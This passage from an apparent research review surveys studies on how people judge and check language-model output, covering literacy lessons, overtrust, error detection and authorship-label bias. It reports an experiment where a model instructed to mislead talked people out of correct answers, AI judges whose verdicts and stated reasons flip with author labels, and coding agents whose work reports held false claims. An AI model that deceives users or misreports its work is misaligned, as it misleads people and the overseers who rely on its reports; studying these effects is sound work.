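Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning how the assistant works made people trust it too much. A technical explanation can make a system seem competent, and people who feel they understand it may be less careful. The group that received the explanation did rate the assistant as easier to use (4.4 out of 5, against 3.9), but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings tested.

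The Neuroscience News report *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* offers some indirect support. It says that people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. Greater knowledge may therefore come with misplaced confidence, although people who know a lot about AI also differ from novices in other ways.

The rest of the cover-letter data fits overtrust less well. People who trusted the assistant more should have accepted more of its suggestions and edited them less, but the two groups hardly differed on either measure. The questionnaire didn't ask about trust directly, but both groups disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors (average agreement was 2.1 out of 5 after the longer video and 1.7 after the shorter one). In interviews, people in both groups said they had noticed mistakes. Some avoided the flawed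 suggestions, others corrected them after accepting them, and nobody described leaving a mistake in.

The researchers also consider that people who understood the assistant may have paid more attention to what the suggestions said than to spelling. These people gave it somewhat more detailed instructions. One wrote "Emphasize and weave my roles in higher education, mental health, and clinician training", while people in the other group tended to write things like "use positive language". But their letters received about the same independent ratings for relevance, clarity and tone as the other group's, so any extra attention to content didn't noticeably improve them.

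What the lesson taught may matter too. Three quarters of the people who saw the shorter video knew that suggestions were likely continuations of their text, compared with 92% of those who saw the longer one, a difference that could be chance. The gap was much larger for knowing that the program filters suggestions before showing them (21% with the shorter video, 79% with the longer). People who hear about a filter may assume that it removes mistakes, but this one removed only duplicates and blocked content. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the experiment shows the danger of explaining quality control incompletely more than the danger of understanding language models.

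Planting content errors, such as invented qualifications and wrong company names, alongside the spelling mistakes would help to separate these explanations. If people trust the assistant too much, they should miss more of both kinds of error than everyone else. If they are concentrating on content, they should miss more misspellings but catch at least as many content errors.

### Why a lesson on the mechanism might help with one error and not another

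The machine video that Chen and colleagues tested also explained how language models work, and its viewers were warier of answers that contradicted themselves. This does not necessarily conflict with the cover-letter result, because the errors were very different.

Learning about next-word prediction gives people no reason to look for misspellings, though it may give them a reason to look for contradictions. A model trained mostly on correctly spelled text should spell well, and Rismani and colleagues got it to make mistakes only by asking for them. Someone who understood the lesson might sensibly have worried less about spelling.

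The tasks also differed. In the trivia task, people had to decide whether to believe an answer, so most of their work was checking. The letter writers had to think of things to say about themselves, watch the time and choose among five suggestions. Research on automation found that people miss more errors when other work competes for their attention, and teaching them how the model works doesn't reduce that other work.

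Chen and colleagues' result is more reliable because they tested far more people, planned the comparison in advance, and compared the machine video with other short videos. But it doesn't show that the lesson helped people reach the right answer.

An experiment that put both contradictions and misspellings into the same text could settle the question. If the lesson on how the model works directs people's attention, it should help them find contradictions but have little effect on how many misspellings they catch, or cause them to miss more.

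### Lessons in AI literacy

Researchers have also tested broader lessons, which usually combine an account of how a model works with warnings and practical advice. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested one such lesson with 36 Estonian high school students, who received eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong. About half of the students had first read that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, along with a description of its limitations and advice on using it sensibly. The rest had read only a general introduction.

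| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Students who read the lesson accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected more right ones, and that difference was significant (p = .025). If rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.4 for students who read the lesson and 0.7 for the others. The study is too small to show that the lesson reduced sensitivity. But the criterion was also lower for students who read the lesson, at about 0.15 compared with 0.5, which means that the lesson made students more willing to reject recommendations without making them any better at telling wrong ones from right ones.

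The students who read the lesson felt better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works, but not detectably better informed about its limitations. The lesson therefore seems to have taught the mechanism better than the limitations. Even when the students rejected a wrong recommendation, they found the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases.

Asking people to be skeptical doesn't seem to help. TRR 318, a research group at Paderborn University, reports an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging them to distrust it didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it. Explaining individual answers doesn't reliably help either. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which explanations of an AI's decisions did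 not, by themselves, reduce overreliance.

A longer lesson with practice produced better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong, then practiced judging answers and improving their requests. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of these requests left out information the chatbot needed.

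Students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the inadequate requests, compared with 66.7% for students who hadn't. They accepted nearly as many of the good requests (74.4% against 79.2%), so they weren't just more suspicious of every request. Using the same kind of calculation as for the math puzzles, their sensitivity to bad requests was about 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. After using an inadequate request, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59% against 28%). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

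This is the most encouraging of these results, but it doesn't show that understanding the mechanism helped, because the workshop also had students practice skills close to those tested. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and left out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. They also didn't test whether students could check facts against outside sources. A workshop with the same practice but no explanation of how models work would show what the explanation adds.

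Training in how to write requests can also improve what the model produces, which leaves people with fewer errors to catch. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After participants received this training, the assistant copied their mistaken rankings less often. Errors still spread through the conversations, so people still needed to check the advice.

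*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested the most elaborate lesson on how models work. Participants played the part of a language model in training by predicting words, imitating sample answers and choosing the responses that a reward model would prefer. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or steered them toward a particular hotel.

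Across the 274 participants, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role play (p = .045). Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the role play seems to have changed people's behavior without making them more distrustful than the video did. But the role play also covered persuasion directly, including how models use emotional appeals. And people became harder to persuade in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so they may have grown more resistant in general without getting better at recognizing manipulation. Among people who paid, those who had done the role play gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no stated cause. That hints at better judgment, but this comparison leaves out everyone who refused.

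### Knowing what an assistant can do

Many reviewers may benefit more from knowing what a particular product can do than from knowing how language models work. A developer who believes an assistant has run its code has less reason to run it again, and one who thinks the assistant has read the current documentation may not look anything up.

O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, collected mistaken beliefs of this kind. They held a workshop with about 45 software engineering researchers, then read 500 conversations about Python programming from a public collection recorded in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot in those conversations couldn't search the web, run code, open files or remember earlier conversations. Users still sent it links and made other requests that assumed it could.

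The conversations can't show for certain what anyone believed, because a person who sends a link may only be trying it out. Other evidence is more direct. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which programmers described ChatGPT as searching Google when the records showed web search was off. One of the researchers also knew of a user who was told by a chatbot that a task would take several weeks, and who came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

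Some mistaken beliefs are about language models in general. One developer asked a model why it had suggested some code and assumed the answer would describe its actual reasoning. Other programmers check code only by asking the model to explain it, but a model's explanation can be wrong even for code it has just written. A colleague of one of the researchers believed uploading a data file would stop a chatbot from making things up about the data. These beliefs give reviewers a reason to skip checks, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure whether people who held them missed more errors.

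A general lesson about next-word prediction might correct the belief that a model's explanations faithfully describe its reasoning, but a developer wouldn't learn from it whether the product on their screen can run code. Even a complete list of the information a system uses may not prevent wrong assumptions about it. In the 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, every participant had such a list for the song recommender, yet all of them at some point assumed it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

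Knowledge about products also goes out of date. The users who expected a chatbot to run code in 2023 were often wrong, but coding agents now run code routinely. A developer who still believes that language models can't run code might dismiss a true report that the tests passed. A developer who knows they can might still accept a false report, so both would do better to look for a record of the test run.

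## Do reviewers expect errors where models make them, and does experience help?

Reviewers who can't check everything check where they expect errors. They mostly base these expectations on how the model did on other tasks, so if they see it do one task well, they tend to trust it with others. With language models, this often leads reviewers to check the wrong places. In the experiments so far, experience corrected people's reliance on a model only when somebody told them which answers had been wrong.

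### Guessing one skill from another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of guessing the human generalization function. The function $b(x \mid x', f)$ is the probability a person gives to model $f$ answering question $x$ correctly, after seeing how it answered another question $x'$. It matters because a better model can produce worse results when people overestimate what else it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A person who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may use it for all their mathematics, including single-variable calculus, and get a higher share of wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

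To measure the function, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgments about test questions on 79 topics, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the researchers favored pairs that were likely to prompt a revision.

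People generalized consistently enough that a small language model trained on these judgments could predict fairly well which pairs of questions would change their beliefs. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would change what people expected on a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a sitcom would not change what they expected on arithmetic. Wrong answers also changed expectations more often than right ones.

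These inferences would be sensible about a person, but they were wrong about Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023. It worked out a soccer player's position after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, then couldn't say which of two short scenarios described something clearly morally wrong. In both cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second right.

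Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations, as estimated by the trained predictor, matched what the models got right. Each question contributes

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, $b$ is the person's expectation, and $\alpha$ sets how much the wrong answers count. With $\alpha = 1$, which suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score. With $\alpha = 99$, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, it had the worst. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

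That is plausible, because a model that answers more questions correctly also gives people more reasons to expect success elsewhere. But at $\alpha = 99$, the score is close to people's average expectation of failure on the questions the model got wrong, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a much weaker model that scored best. This one-point reversal, estimated from 500 sampled pairs, could easily be noise. It seems more important that, for all eight models, people would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of being right even on questions it got wrong.

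The survey was about when to use a model, not when to check its work. The same belief probably affects both, because a person who expects the next answer to be right has less reason to look at it closely.

### Easy questions were never safe

A cautious reviewer might trust a model only on easy questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether that would have worked with 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as adjusting a conference schedule. They rated each question's difficulty by how often people expected a human to fail it.

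On average, models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, but there was rarely a level of difficulty at which errors were unlikely. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on simple science questions. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more and still fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

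The way models failed had also changed. Early models often replied with something that wasn't an answer, which any reader would notice. Later models, trained to follow instructions, more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to many of the anagrams, because those are simple to verify. On the other tasks they often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognize as hard. Their expectations about difficulty were therefore roughly right but did little to help them catch errors. Most of them were not experts, and someone who doesn't know the largest city within 98 kilometers of Altea, Spain, can't do much to judge a model's answer, even if they suspect it may be wrong.

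### Where current models fail

Those models are long out of date, and the best current ones make far fewer errors on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find straightforward, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

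Some of that fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and errs at random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. If it got the same questions wrong every time, the consistent score would have stayed near 97%. The remaining errors therefore seem to be scattered across questions that the model can usually answer, which makes them hard to anticipate. A reviewer who sees the model answer a question correctly once can't assume it will do so next time.

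*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports something similar for grade-school mathematics problems. Across 21 models, the median model answered 94% of the problems correctly in their standard wording. Of the problems it got right, it failed 18% in at least one rewording. It could also solve 64% of the problems it had got wrong when they were worded differently. A reviewer could do a quick check by asking the question again in other words and looking harder wherever the answers disagree.

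Errors are easier to anticipate by type of skill. Of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, 73% involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped the models much less than it did with text. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, models' counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. On 62% of the counting questions, all eight models tested before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra failed all three tries. Asking a second model to check the first would probably not help on such questions.

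These questions come from tests that researchers built to expose weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues chose theirs partly because a failure would be surprising, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary work. But the tests show how a reviewer's view of the model can lead them to check the wrong things. Counting mugs is trivial for a person, so a reviewer who thinks of the model as a capable colleague will not recount the items in a chart it has described. A reviewer who thinks of it as autocomplete will correctly expect wording to matter, but has little reason to suspect a miscount of the mugs, because "four" is a likely word. A reviewer who thinks of it as an agent has no reason to suspect one, because miscounting the mugs serves no goal.

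### Judging the answer itself

A reviewer who expects errors in the wrong places could still do well by judging each answer on its merits. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

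Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing. People scored 0.59 to 0.60 with the three models tested, while the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. Assuming normal distributions, these scores correspond to a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.3 for the people and about 1 for the models. The models' confidence contained information that could distinguish many of the wrong answers from the right ones, but the text didn't convey it to readers.

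People were also overconfident in the models on the multiple-choice questions. This was probably partly because the researchers included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only about half of them right. People whose experience came from easier questions would have expected better. But the selection doesn't explain why people were poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, because the models' own confidence separated the two much better on the same questions.

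Long explanations also made people more confident in answers than short ones did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

Wording that matched the model's confidence did help. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write versions of their answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure". When they analyzed only the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, they found that people's estimates became more accurate. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one.

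### Flaws in a model's reasoning

Many current models show their reasoning, which should give reviewers more to check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to read a model's step-by-step reasoning about a moral question, such as whether the behavior described alongside a picture was acceptable. Each person saw one example, which the researchers had either left intact or altered to contain a single flaw. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

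| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error | Sensitivity, $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 15.5% | |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

The sensitivity figures are calculated from the published percentages, counting reports of an error in flawless reasoning as false alarms. People noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60% of omissions. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models.

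People who missed a flaw trusted the system almost as much as people who read flawless reasoning did (3.1 and 3.2 out of 7), while those who spotted one trusted it much less (2.0). Across the whole study, people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues say their findings don't show that agreement makes people careless. Participants answered the error question first, so finding a flaw may have turned them against the verdict. Or they may have disliked the verdict and looked for a reason to reject it.

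People reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded confident than when it was hedged (40% against 50%). The researchers interpret this as a sign that confidence made people scrutinize the reasoning less. But these rates appear to include reasoning that had no flaw, because people reported an error about 58% of the time across the three kinds of flawed reasoning. A confident tone may therefore have made people more reluctant to report an error, whether or not there was one, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

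One result suggests that expecting the right kind of error can improve checking. When Park and colleagues gave the same task to AI models, the models caught 31% of the omissions if asked generally to find errors and 79% if the request described the three kinds of flaw. False alarms stayed at 20%, so $d'$ rose from about 0.3 to 1.6. Asking specifically about missing steps raised the catch rate to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%, so $d'$ fell back to about 1.3. The researchers asked people only the general question, so we don't know whether describing likely errors would help human reviewers as much.

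### Do mistakes on easy tasks put people off?

If people judge a model as they would a person, a failure on an easy task should damage its reputation more than a failure on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complicated branching ones. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and each participant saw it fail on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

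Bids fell as failures increased, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. (The averages round to 23 and 25 cents, which makes the gap look larger.) The experiment was precise enough to rule out a gap much larger than three cents. Two additional failures of any kind lowered bids by only two or three cents, so a gap small enough to go undetected may still matter somewhat.

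The participants' opinions did change a little more. Those who saw failures on easy diagrams lowered their expectations of AI's usefulness more than the others, though the evidence for this is modest. Anthis and colleagues also found signs of the predicted effect among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Perhaps everyone else has already heard that these systems make silly mistakes. The researchers suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors as long as it is easy to see, as it was here.

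The bids also responded weakly to the tool's record. If the tool kept succeeding 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, the chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. The best record was therefore worth 20 cents more than the worst, but bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool. Even so, they had just watched ten results and seen a summary of them, and they adjusted their bids much less than the results justified.

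The average bid can't show whether people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams then distrusted it specifically on simple diagrams, which would be more useful to know for reviewing.

### Learning from a track record

The participants in that experiment saw every failure. Outside a laboratory, people often have to judge a model without learning whether its answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the participant, the model argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions they discussed. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

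The table shows how often the model changed people's minds on that fifth question. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose a question the participant was unsure about. In the third, they chose one the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer.

| Participant's own answer | Model's record on the first four questions | Persuaded, if told the right answers | Persuaded, if not told |
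|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | All right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | All wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | All right | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct | All wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who learned the right answer after each conversation relied much less on the model that had misled them. Those who didn't learn the answers made no such distinction. The always-wrong model's apparent advantage in the bottom row (48% against 38%) is within the range of chance, but that model, which had been wrong four times out of four, still persuaded almost half of the people who didn't learn the answers to abandon a correct answer they had been nearly certain of.

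Feedback also led some people into errors. The 67% in the third row all gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. They had good reason to trust the model, which had just corrected them on two questions that they had been confidently wrong about. A reviewer can use a model's good record to estimate how often it is right, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

The people without feedback noticed some of the model's errors. In the third experiment's first four conversations, arguments for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 81% for right answers. They resisted many of the false arguments but didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable, so they entered the fifth conversation as open to persuasion as anyone else. In the second experiment, people without feedback also rated the always-wrong model as mistaken more often than the always-right one, yet followed both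 equally. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have seen signs of learning that didn't appear in people's behavior.

Whether people resisted a false argument depended mainly on whether they already knew the answer. Across all four experiments, when people had been 90% confident in their own answer, the models were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When people had been 50% confident, the difference was about one point. This is discouraging for anyone who uses a model because they don't know the answer.

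People also didn't learn from experience why the model was wrong. In the first experiment, someone had told the model to mislead them, but people who had watched it be wrong every time thought honest mistakes were an equally likely explanation, or about so. Even complete feedback on the answers therefore didn't lead them to the right explanation, although the two explanations would call for different checks.

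Jones and colleagues measured persuasion over five short conversations in one session, with no reward for accuracy. Most models also don't try to talk users out of correct answers. Months of ordinary use might teach people more than one session does, or might make them complacent.

### Models and people as advisers

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the models with human participants. The models persuaded people of the answer they were arguing for 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the humans. This doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust each other, because the experiment varied the advice and not what participants were told about its source. Every adviser was called "an advisor", and participants were never told whether it was a person. The model, GPT-5, wrote messages about four times as long as the humans' and used mathematics in 59% of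 its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. When arguing for a right answer, it also made false statements less often (5% against 35%).

The people with human advisers offer a better comparison, though the researchers didn't plan it as a test of belief. Asked afterwards, 53% of them thought they had been talking to an AI. Those who thought this and those who didn't had been persuaded at similar rates, 51% in one group and 47% in the other. With only about 60 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten points, and being persuaded may have influenced what people guessed. Still, this limited evidence suggests that the arguments mattered more than who people thought was making them.

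A good record helped the models more than it helped the humans. Models that had been right on all four earlier questions won the final argument 90% of the time, compared with 55% for those right on two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, which would make its record a better guide. Or the humans may have wasted a good record by giving bad explanations, such as defending a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, because the experimenters had assigned them answers that they often didn't understand.

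### The errors that reviewers find out about

Most reviewers get feedback mainly from the errors they catch and those that later cause visible trouble, which can mislead them about where errors are. Suppose a model's reasoning contains 100 omissions and 100 contradictions, and a reviewer catches them at the rates that Park and colleagues measured. The reviewer will find about 39 omissions and 69 contradictions, and will reasonably conclude that contradictions are more common. If they then spend more time looking for contradictions, they will find even more, and their next estimate will be further off.

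Knowledge of the subject may protect people less than they expect. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at first, but were no harder to talk out of those answers. People who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Park and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Beck and colleagues, in which attitudes toward AI predicted how well people caught errors better than demographics did. People with favorable attitudes tended to rely on AI too much. These correlations can't show that liking AI makes people careless. People who rarely check may like AI more because they seldom see it fail.

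A reviewer could get better feedback by choosing a few answers at random and checking them completely. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, thorough checks of 60 random answers will turn up three errors on average, probably including some that the reviewer would otherwise have passed. That is too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but continuing the checks for several months would show which kinds of error the reviewer tends to miss. The experiments on feedback suggest that this should help people adjust how much they rely on a model. They don't show whether it would also teach people where to look, because the always-wrong adviser's errors had no pattern to learn.

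## How beliefs about the author change ratings of the same text

To test whether beliefs about the author affect preference ratings, researchers keep the text the same and change only the label saying who wrote it. Any difference in ratings beyond chance must then come from the label. An AI label often, but not always, lowers a text's rating, and AI judges can react to it more strongly than people do. These results apply less well to the raters who produce training data, because those raters know that a model wrote every answer they compare.

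### Swapping the labels on two passages

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) uses *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people each read five pairs and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and the rest saw swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

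| Share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The 13.7 points are the difference between the two labelings. Compared with no labels, correct labels reduced how often people chose GPT-4's passages by 7.5 points, or about one choice in 13. People who saw labels also decided faster, in about 90 seconds instead of 116, which is consistent with the label replacing some of the reading.

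Queneau's fame may explain part of the effect on people. The human label named him and the translator, while the AI label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". The bias stayed about the same size both times, but only AI judges took part in these replications, so they don't show how much of the 13.7 points came from Queneau's name.

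One of the 30 exercises was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, so anyone could check it for errors. The human version never used the forbidden letter "e", while GPT-4's version used it nine times. When the faulty version was correctly labeled as GPT-4's, 12 of 31 people chose it, compared with 6 of 33 when it was labeled as human. That drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the human label made people more forgiving of the error. AI judges chose the faulty version more often with the false label (23 of 36 runs) than with the correct one (11 of 38). One of them praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". This is only one exercise, but it suggests that labels affect people's choices most when there is nothing definite to check.

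The AI judges also gave reasons, which changed along with the labels. They chose GPT-4's attempt at Cockney dialect in 9 of 39 runs with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with the labels swapped. One judge praised the human version's phonetic spelling when the labels were correct, and another called the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible" when they were swapped. In a larger set of 5,846 paired judgments, swapping the labels changed the verdict about a third of the time. The models wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons can't show what caused the choice. Someone who reads an explanation to decide whether to trust the verdict will find a sensible argument whichever version the judge chose.

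Other experiments have found smaller effects on people, or none. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories that carried an AI label, a human label or no label, and the average differences were small and not significant. Readers assumed that stories labeled as AI-written had taken much less time to write, and those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more. Readers with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label, while those with positive attitudes showed little or no reluctance. The study was too small to rule out a modest penalty. Its task also differed from Haverals and Martin's, whose participants had to choose between a human and a machine on every question, which would draw attention to the label.

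### Papers that disclose how their authors used AI

AI judges' reactions to labels matter because AI systems now do part of the reviewing. The organizers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave the committee members deciding on 22,977 papers an AI-written review of each one. Another conference, ICLR, now requires every paper to include a section on how its authors used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR and changed only that section. Six AI reviewers rated the resulting versions in 23,652 reviews. The table compares each disclosure statement with one saying that the authors had used no AI.

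| What the statement said AI had done | Change in rating, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Reviewers with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 | 0 of 6 |
| Written code | −0.03 to +0.09 | 0 of 4 |
| Helped with the research | −0.05 to +0.05 | 0 of 4 |
| Planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper | −0.48 to +0.03 | 3 of 6 |
| Done everything | −4.12 to −0.22 | 6 of 6 |

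The ranges cover all the reviewers, whether they were asked for a rating alone or for a written review first. For the three kinds of assistance, the experiment rules out an average penalty much larger than 0.2 points. Even small penalties can matter to an author. In a simulation where one AI reviewer picked the best 27% of papers, disclosing that an agent had run the experiments caused 8% to 18% of accepted papers to be rejected, beyond those that a second review would have rejected anyway. Those figures apply only to the reviewers that penalized the disclosure.

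Reviewers usually penalized supposedly AI-written papers less when they wrote a review before giving a rating. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most extreme reviewer, took off 4.12 points when asked only for a rating and 0.51 when it wrote a review first. Having to discuss the paper may reduce the label's effect on the rating.

It is less clear that these penalties are mistakes. Readers in the style experiment had the whole passage in front of them, so the author's identity added nothing relevant to the question. But a research paper reports work that its readers didn't see, and the same words can describe experiments run well or badly. Given how often Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in the coding agents' work reports they checked, a reviewer could reasonably worry more about experiments that an agent ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine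 the code and data, whereas these reviewers lowered the rating without checking anything. That is good advice for reviewers who can check, but for those who can't, the right penalty depends on how much more often agents' experiments go wrong, which this study didn't measure.

Leysen and colleagues tested only one wording for each level of AI use. The statement that AI had done everything was also the only statement of AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the paper, so the reviewers may have reacted to that omission as well as to the AI use. Leysen and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether such a statement changes a human reviewer's rating.

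### When a model wrote every answer

According to research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), people trust AI-written text less mainly when they believe that some of the texts around them come from AI and some don't. If so, much of this distrust should disappear when people compare two chatbot answers for training data, since both answers come from a model.

The arithmetic of preference ratings points the same way. Developers commonly turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

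$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are scores for how good the rater finds each answer. If a rater thinks less of anything a machine writes, both scores fall by the same amount and the preference doesn't change.

A rater's view of language models can still affect the comparison by changing what the rater wants from an answer. Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one begins with "I'm so sorry to hear your news." A rater with the person view may consider this good manners, one with the autocomplete view may consider it false, and one with the agent view may suspect flattery. If a rater takes half a point off on this scale for that opening, the chance that the rater prefers that answer falls from 50% to 38%, even if all three raters agree on every fact in both answers.

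Beliefs about the author should matter most for personal messages. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan read texts ranging from encyclopedia entries to letters of thanks, then told them what share of each text AI had supposedly written or edited. Readers' opinions of the author generally fell, most sharply for social and interpersonal writing, where they felt that human sincerity and effort were lacking. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. But these readers were judging a person who had supposedly used AI. A chatbot's answer isn't presented as a friend's writing, so a rater has less reason to feel cheated by it.

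### Why raters prefer less human-like answers

*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) provides the best evidence that raters hold models to a different standard. It scores how human an answer sounds by using GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how much more probable the text is after "He said" or "She said" than after "It said". A greeting such as "Hello!" scores high, while a piece of computer code scores low. Across more than 400,000 examples from five preference datasets, the preferred answers sounded less human on average than the rejected ones.

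The difference was small. It was largest in PRISM, a collection of ratings by about 1,500 people from 75 countries, where preferred answers were 4% less human-like. Preferred replies to greetings were more human-like, but that difference could be due to chance.

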